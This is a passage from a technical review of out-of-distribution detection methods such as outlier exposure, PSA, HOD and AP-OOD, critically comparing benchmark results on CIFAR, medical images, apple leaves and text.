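The alternatives were not reliable either. Deep ensembles did worse on average than a simple classifier that took the network's logits as input. Shafaei and colleagues suspected that adversarial training, which adds images slightly altered to mislead the network, had hurt the ensembles. The PixelCNN++ likelihood was sometimes worse than guessing. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but average accuracies there were only between 60% and 78%.

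These results are good evidence against training on a single, narrow outlier dataset, but weaker evidence against outlier training in general, because each classifier learned from only one dataset or from random noise. The OE experiments later that year used much more varied surrogate outliers, also tested on unfamiliar datasets, and got far better results. Some of the errors in the earlier results may also come from thresholds that did not suit the third dataset, since accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking.

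### Known classes among the outliers

Drawing ID images and outliers from different datasets is not enough if the datasets share classes. *OpenOOD* removed 2,502 of the 10,000 images in the Tiny ImageNet test set because they showed CIFAR-100 classes. If a test kept these images and labelled them as outliers, a detector that perfectly recognised unknown classes would score them like any other ID images. It would perform at chance on a quarter of the comparisons between outliers and ID images, so its AUROC would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. A detector that only recognised which dataset each image came from could score 1.0.

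Surrogate outliers can also overlap with the classes a classifier is trained on. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 203 of the 800 ImageNet classes they considered using with CIFAR because those classes were too closely related to CIFAR's. A hospital that collects surrogate X-rays from other departments would need to check them for diseases its classifier was trained to recognize.

CIFAR-10 was drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, and using surrogate outliers from the same source greatly improved near-OOD detection for CIFAR-10. These surrogates became harder to obtain after the dataset was withdrawn in 2020. Researchers who now use ImageNet photographs are therefore not repeating the earlier outlier exposure (OE) experiments, even if everything else is the same.

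### Detecting classes instead of datasets

In 2021, Yang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, semantically coherent OOD detection. It labels test images as ID or OOD by what they show, regardless of which dataset they come from. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, a dog from Tiny ImageNet counts as ID, so a detector is wrong to flag it for looking like a Tiny ImageNet picture. The training data include an unlabeled set that mixes known and unknown classes, much like wild data.

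*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) continues this work with a method called PSA. It trains a classifier on the labelled images for 30 passes, records their energy scores, and then sorts the unlabelled images into three groups. For CIFAR-10, an image counts as ID if it looks more ID-like than 90% of the labelled images did, and as an outlier if it looks less ID-like than 70% of them did. PSA discards the images in between. It repeats the sorting during training, then retrains the network on the final groups.

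The unlabeled images come from Tiny ImageNet, and the results are averages over six test sets. UDG, an older method, clusters the images and treats an unlabeled image as in-distribution (ID) if a known class dominates its cluster.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 50.0 | 0.838 | 81.7 | 0.793 |
| Outlier Exposure | 50.5 | 0.889 | 80.1 | 0.785 |
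| UDG | 36.2 | 0.938 | 75.5 | 0.796 |
| PSA | 13.1 | 0.975 | 60.4 | 0.845 |

A plain CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outliers had an FPR95 of 46.0 and an AUROC of 0.929, so OE made detection worse. Peng and colleagues attribute this to networks trained on unsorted outliers, which they say focus on low-level differences between datasets and neglect what the images show. That is plausible, but OE also treated every unlabeled image as an outlier, including images of known classes, and these wrong labels alone could explain much of the decline. A test with clean surrogates and test images sorted by class would distinguish between the two explanations.

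PSA's success suggests that outlier training can still work under the stricter rules if it starts with careful sorting. Discarding the uncertain images lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 20.5 to 13.1. The choice of thresholds had a larger effect. With the outlier threshold set so that 10% of labelled images fall below it, lowering the ID threshold from the 90th to the 60th percentile raised FPR95 from 13.7 to 85.3. A hospital would have no labelled outliers for tuning these thresholds. Tiny ImageNet also supplied one of the six test sets, so part of the test used outliers like those in training.

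The stricter rules suit a hospital with several scanners, where the detector should raise an alarm for a new disease but not for a new scanner. Zhang and colleagues include a related test for ImageNet, which adds in-distribution images that are corrupted, in other styles such as drawings, or from a newer collection. They found this test a serious challenge for every current method.

### Generated near outliers

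Mukhoti and colleagues tried to avoid the arbitrary choice of test datasets by generating outliers from the ID data. They trained an image generator with two additions to its usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual generator loss} + \lambda_p\, d(x,\hat x) - \lambda_s\, I(\hat x)$$

Here $d$ is the visual difference between a training image $x$ and a generated image $\hat x$, and $I$ is the disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers about $\hat x$. The weights $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ balance the two. The generator therefore produces images that look like the training data but don't clearly belong to any known class. Mukhoti and colleagues kept only images with moderate disagreement, because very low values suggest a known class and very high values suggest an image unlike the training data.

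The generated images were much harder to detect than standard outliers. A 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.790 on CIFAR-10 and 0.564 on the generated images. On ImageNet, the best Vision Transformer's AUROC fell from 0.914 on ImageNet-O, a standard outlier set, to 0.847 on the generated images. Five-member ensembles also did worse on the generated images.

The generated images were good surrogates as well. These are AUROCs for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 after training with OE:

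| Surrogates | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
| House numbers | – | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.830 | – | 0.831 |
| Generated | 0.870 | 0.817 | 0.844 |

The gains from generated outliers are larger here than in the 2018 experiments with a weaker generator. But neither real surrogate set is large or varied, so the comparison doesn't show that generated images can replace a collection such as OpenImages.

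Mukhoti and colleagues also found that models that did better on the generated images generally did better on standard tests. They suggest that researchers might not need real outliers to evaluate a detector. This assumes that standard tests predict performance in use, which is in doubt. Many of the generated images are patches of known objects in a strange order, and an X-ray rearranged this way would be a poor substitute for one showing a new pneumonia in an otherwise normal chest.

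### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better benchmarks and better scores won't solve the underlying problem, which is that the scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and a Mahalanobis score measures whether the features are far from those of the training data. Both scores can flag an ambiguous image of a known class and miss an unknown object.

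One simple demonstration used dogs as outliers for a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Training did not require the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537.

Li and colleagues then looked for the same problem in four networks trained on ImageNet, including two Vision Transformers. For each set of outliers, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate in-distribution features from outlier features. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the harder outliers, and they treat its remaining error as unavoidable for any detector that uses the features. That conclusion is too strong, because the classifier was linear and used only the network's penultimate layer. A more flexible detector, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

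In another experiment, Li and colleagues used the test outliers to reduce the features to a smaller number of directions. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so the features contain useful information that a detector can't isolate without access to the outliers.

Li and colleagues conclude that the usual remedies don't correct the mismatch. Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on selected inputs, but its predictions on others may still be confident. They also reject ensembles, larger models, an extra class for unknown inputs and generative density models as general solutions.

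A detector can be useful on the inputs it meets in practice even if it can't tell in general whether an input is out of distribution. For example, if unfamiliar diseases usually make a classifier less confident, its confidence can help specialists decide which X-rays to examine. The plain softmax score measures only a classifier's confidence in its prediction, but on near OOD for CIFAR-10 it ranks an in-distribution image above an outlier 88% of the time.

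The general question also has no single best answer, because the ideal ranking depends on the outliers. In Li and colleagues' experiment with feature directions, knowing the outliers improved detection considerably. This result also supports training on outliers when a team has good examples of what it expects to meet, because a classifier trained on such examples addresses the right question for those outliers.

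This reply requires evidence about the likely outliers. A hospital could leave out each known disease in turn, train its classifier on the rest, and check whether the detector flags the omitted one. Good results would support using the detector for similar diseases, but it could still miss a new disease whose X-rays share all the features the classifier has learned, as the dogs did with the cats.

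## Tests on agricultural, medical and text data

Training on outliers usually improves detection on data from real applications, but the gain varies widely. For a classifier of apple-leaf diseases, training on 1,600 unrelated photographs was enough to detect flowers almost perfectly. For a classifier of skin conditions, training on over a thousand cases of rare conditions raised the AUROC on other rare conditions only from 0.72 to 0.79. In a 2020 benchmark on chest X-rays, no method detected unseen diseases significantly better than chance.

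### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

Shah's study, a preprint from May 2026, uses photographs of apple leaves in five classes, one healthy and four diseased. The classifier is an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 8,527 leaf images. The training outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that ImageNet classifiers tend to label with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. These are the AUROCs, with the average accuracy over the five classes on the right:

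| Detector | ImageNet-O in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | no | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 93.4% |
| Energy, no outliers | no | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 93.4% |
| Separate yes/no outputs | no | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 94.2% |
| WOODS | mixed with leaves | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 91.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 93.6% |
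| Energy training | yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 92.3% |
| Extra class | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 94.4% |

The softmax baseline does worse than random guessing on cars and flowers, so it is easy to beat. Replacing softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class lets an input score low on all five classes. This change nearly doubles the AUROC on flowers, with no outliers in training. WOODS scores slightly lower on flowers, even though half of the mixture it trained on consisted of outliers.

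The extra class did better than OE and energy training, which used the same 1,600 images and also treated every one as an outlier. Shah leaves the extra class out of the ranking and treats it as an approximate upper bound because it uses labelled outliers from the start, but the other two methods had the same information.

The extra-class network's lead may have more to do with how Shah trained it. Its training restarted from the ImageNet weights, while OE and energy training made small adjustments to the finished leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate. The extra-class network could therefore more easily learn features that separate leaves from everything else. It also used the yes/no outputs that had helped so much on their own. Shah tried training with the OE loss from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but found it unstable with only about 10,000 images.

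The narrow range of the ID data probably helped too. Every ID image shows apple leaves, so a network can reject flowers by learning what this collection looks like. Shah counts flowers as near OOD, but an AUROC of 0.999 suggests they are easy for a network trained this way. Most of the other detectors did about as well on cars as on flowers. A leaf disease missing from the training data would be a much harder test, and Shah could have used the original collection's rarer classes, which the study left out, for this. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, an extra class scored by its outlier output alone did poorly on unfamiliar classes from the same source.

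The study tests no ensemble and reports only one density-based result. Scoring flowers by their distance to the five nearest training images in feature space gave an AUROC of 0.81 with the plain classifier, so its features already separated most flowers from leaves. After energy training, the same method reached 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the energy score. Shah gives the softmax baseline as 0.58 in the text but 0.415 in the table. The two figures add up to almost 1, so one calculation may have reversed the sign of the score.

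### Getting WOODS to train

In Shah's first attempt with WOODS, the algorithm raised one of its penalty weights in every pass through the data until the weight exceeded 20. The classifier's validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of leaf images rose from about −8 towards 0, which made the images look more like outliers.

To stabilise training, Shah cut the step size for $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.001, relaxed the limit on the detection loss from 0.05 to 0.1, and capped the penalty weight $\beta$ at 5, which the original method does not do. OE and energy training were also sensitive to the learning rate, but they have fewer settings to tune. Shah ran everything on a single Apple M2 chip with only small searches over settings, so better tuning might change how the methods rank.

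The test also removes the main advantage of WOODS, access to the real outliers. The mixture given to WOODS contained 1,505 leaf images and the 1,600 ImageNet-O photographs, but no cars, textures or flowers from the test sets. Shah expects real systems to collect an even larger share of outliers, which would help WOODS, but a much smaller share seems more likely for a camera in an apple orchard.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar medical image

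Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, used frontal and side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and slides of lymph-node tissue as ID data. They divided OOD images by the mistake that would bring them to the classifier:

| Kind of OOD image | Examples for frontal chest X-rays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | Everyday photographs, digits, X-rays of hands | Many methods did well, except on tissue slides |
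| Incorrectly prepared | Side views, children's X-rays | Many methods did well, except on tissue slides |
| Unseen disease | Collapsed lung, enlarged heart | No method did significantly better than chance on either kind of chest X-ray |

Every detector used some labelled outliers, at least to set its threshold. To test detection of unrelated images, Cao and colleagues trained on three randomly chosen groups of outliers and tested on the other groups. To test detection of unseen chest diseases, they trained on one disease and tested on three others.

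The best detector on average was a binary classifier trained on the main network's features. It beat the Mahalanobis detector, ODIN and several autoencoders, which compress and rebuild an image and flag it if the result is a poor copy. Shafaei and colleagues found almost the opposite on everyday images, even though the two studies shared code for the methods they both tested. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the data and tasks. They also suspect that their binary classifier benefited from training on three groups of outliers instead of one.

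The binary classifier's average score is a poor reason to choose it for finding new diseases, because it failed at that task, as did every other method. Its training outliers in that test came from a single disease, which may be too little variety to learn from. However, ERD also did no better than guessing on the NIH chest X-rays, even though it trains on wild data that contains the new diseases.

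### Rare skin conditions as training outliers

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 26 common skin conditions and used 199 rarer ones as outliers. They split the rarer conditions into 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing, with no condition or patient in more than one group. All the photographs came from the same 17 clinical sites, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising that the outliers came from a different source.

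Their method, hierarchical outlier detection (HOD), gives each of the 68 training outlier conditions its own class. For a case $x$ with condition $y$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sum_{c \in G(y)} p_c(x)$$

where $G(y)$ is the set of all common conditions if $y$ is common, and the set of all training outlier conditions if it is rare. The left-hand term rewards naming the exact condition. The right-hand term only rewards putting the case in the correct group. The OOD score is the total probability of the outlier classes. If an unfamiliar rash gets 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 from three of these classes and nothing from the others, its score is 0.45, although it does not closely match any of them.

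| Detector | Trained on outliers | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | no | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis | no | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One extra class | yes | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 extra classes, $\lambda = 0$ | yes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| HOD, $\lambda = 0.1$ | yes | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Ensemble of five HOD networks | yes | 0.816 | 75.6% |

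OE barely helps here. The classifier gets nearly a third of the common-condition cases wrong, which means that many ID cases are probably ambiguous, and OE trains the network to treat outliers as ambiguous too. This is the euro-coin problem from the theory, and an extra class for outliers avoids it. Most of HOD's further improvement comes from dividing the outliers into separate classes, since the group term adds only 0.011. With $\lambda$ at 1, the AUROC falls to 0.713 and accuracy to 50.5%.

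Adding more outlier conditions improved detection, from an AUROC of 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau, but the last two gains are only about as large as the variation between training runs. The number of cases also rose from 230 to 1,111, so the test does not separate the effect of more conditions from that of more cases.

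Combining five networks raised the AUROC by about 0.02, and a selected mixture of networks with different pretraining reached 0.830. All the networks in these ensembles had trained on outliers, so the results show that outlier training and ensembling work well together, but not whether an ensemble trained without outliers could have matched HOD.

This is fairly encouraging evidence for a hospital collecting its own rare cases as surrogates for new diseases, since training needs only cases that its classifier already leaves out. The detector would still miss many new conditions or raise many false alarms, though. Even HOD had a false positive rate of 66% at a true positive rate of 95%.

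### Density on medical images

The Mahalanobis detector performed worst of the methods tested on skin conditions. Guha Roy and colleagues suggest that they had too few cases to fit it reliably, because the covariance matrix of 512 features has about 262,000 entries and some conditions were much rarer than others.

It does much better in a larger benchmark that includes changes of equipment and hospital. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 methods that work on an already trained classifier, using tissue slides, video frames from gallbladder surgery and brain scans as ID data. These are AUROCs on near OOD:

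| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgery | Brain scans | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Dropout | 0.558 | 0.501 | 0.532 | 0.530 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |

Dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by averaging several predictions from one network, randomly switching off some of its units each time. Here it does no better than the softmax baseline. Confidence can be badly misleading on these images. The surgical classifier gave an average probability of 79% when it identified a grasper in familiar videos, but 94% when it applied that label to unfamiliar robotic instruments.

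The multi-layer version of Mahalanobis, which performed best, combines distances from different depths of the network. Logistic regression sets the weights using labelled ID images and labelled outliers, the latter drawn from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. The method is therefore a small outlier classifier with density scores as its inputs.

The method is also better at recognising a new scanner than a new disease. On tissue slides, it separated familiar tumours photographed with other scanners from the ID data with an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.918 for the near-OOD sets. Its performance dropped sharply on a different tumour type from the same scanner and laboratory. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that flagging scanner changes is useful in medicine because classifiers often perform poorly after such changes, but it would not help a hospital that only wants alarms for new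 diseases.

### Adding outliers to a text detector

Language models offer a cleaner test of what outliers add, because the same detector can run with or without them. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of the usual Mahalanobis detector for text. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, and the detector averages these vectors over the whole text. If ordinary texts contain one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while outliers contain (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both average to (0, 0) and the detector cannot tell them apart.

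AP-OOD learns several directions $w_j$ and gives more weight to tokens that point along them. For a text with token vectors $z_s$, it computes

$$a_j = \sum_s \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^{\top} z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w_j^{\top} z_t}}\; w_j^{\top} z_s, \qquad d^2 = \sum_j (a_j - \mu_j)^2$$

where $\mu_j$ is the same weighted average over all tokens in the ID data. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, ordinary texts in the example have $a = 1.93$ and outliers have $a = 0$. The squared distance is therefore 0 for the first and about 3.7 for the second. Without outliers, training keeps $d^2$ small on ID texts. When outliers are available, AP-OOD switches to the hypersphere classifier's loss, which also pushes their distances up.

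In the first test, the ID data were BBC news articles that a model had learned to summarise, and the surrogates were general web text. The figures are FPR95 in percent:

| Detector | Training outliers | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit | Chats | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | none | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| AP-OOD | none | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Binary classifier | 10,000 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
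| AP-OOD | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Better pooling removes most of the errors even without outlier training, but a plain binary classifier trained on outliers still beats AP-OOD trained without them. In easy cases, a few outliers can be enough. With only eight, AP-OOD and the binary classifier were nearly perfect on Reddit posts and chats. Hofmann and colleagues chose AP-OOD's settings using held-out surrogate outliers, so the results reported without outliers still depend on them to some extent.

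Outlier training was less dependable for a model that translates English into French. Here AP-OOD used 100,000 surrogates from a collection of web pages:

| Test outliers | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, with outliers | FPR95, no outliers | FPR95, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koran | 0.785 | 0.980 | 91.1 | 11.6 |
| Subtitles | 0.874 | 0.954 | 66.4 | 29.3 |
| News from 2014 | 0.564 | 0.899 | 95.1 | 63.2 |
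| Medical documents | 0.802 | 0.813 | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| Legal documents | 0.632 | 0.603 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Mean of 8 sets | 0.748 | 0.883 | 75.3 | 49.4 |

The mean improves greatly, but the detector accepts more medical and legal documents than before. Legal documents may resemble the ID text more than they resemble typical web pages, which would repeat the hazy X-ray problem. A result from another detector in the comparison supports this explanation. That detector subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to the surrogates from the distance to the ID data, and its AUROC on legal documents was 0.301, far worse than guessing.

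### Real data, staged outliers

Application data have problems that the standard benchmarks mostly lack, such as unequal class sizes, known classes that the classifier itself confuses, and too few images for stable training. The outliers are often still artificial, such as cars among images from an apple orchard. Hofmann and colleagues also tested AP-OOD on recordings of industrial machines, where it reached an FPR95 of 22.4 without outlier training, compared with 36.4 for the softmax baseline. But the outliers were other types of machine, while a factory would mostly want to detect faults in the machines it has.

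*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) replaces some of the known objects in street images with objects drawn by an image generator. It trains an object detector to locate the generated objects and assign them to an extra class, and finds that the detector can also use this class for real unfamiliar objects.

None of the application tests described here used a wild batch collected by a deployed system. Shah assembled the mixture for WOODS by hand, so the tests don't measure how common real outliers are or how much they change from month to month. The dermatology study comes closest to real use because its outliers are patients from the same clinics, but rare conditions make up 44% of its test cases, compared with about 20% of the original records. Guha Roy and colleagues point out that a clinic's detector would also encounter rare conditions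 it had trained on. Their test leaves these out, so it may be too hard in that respect.
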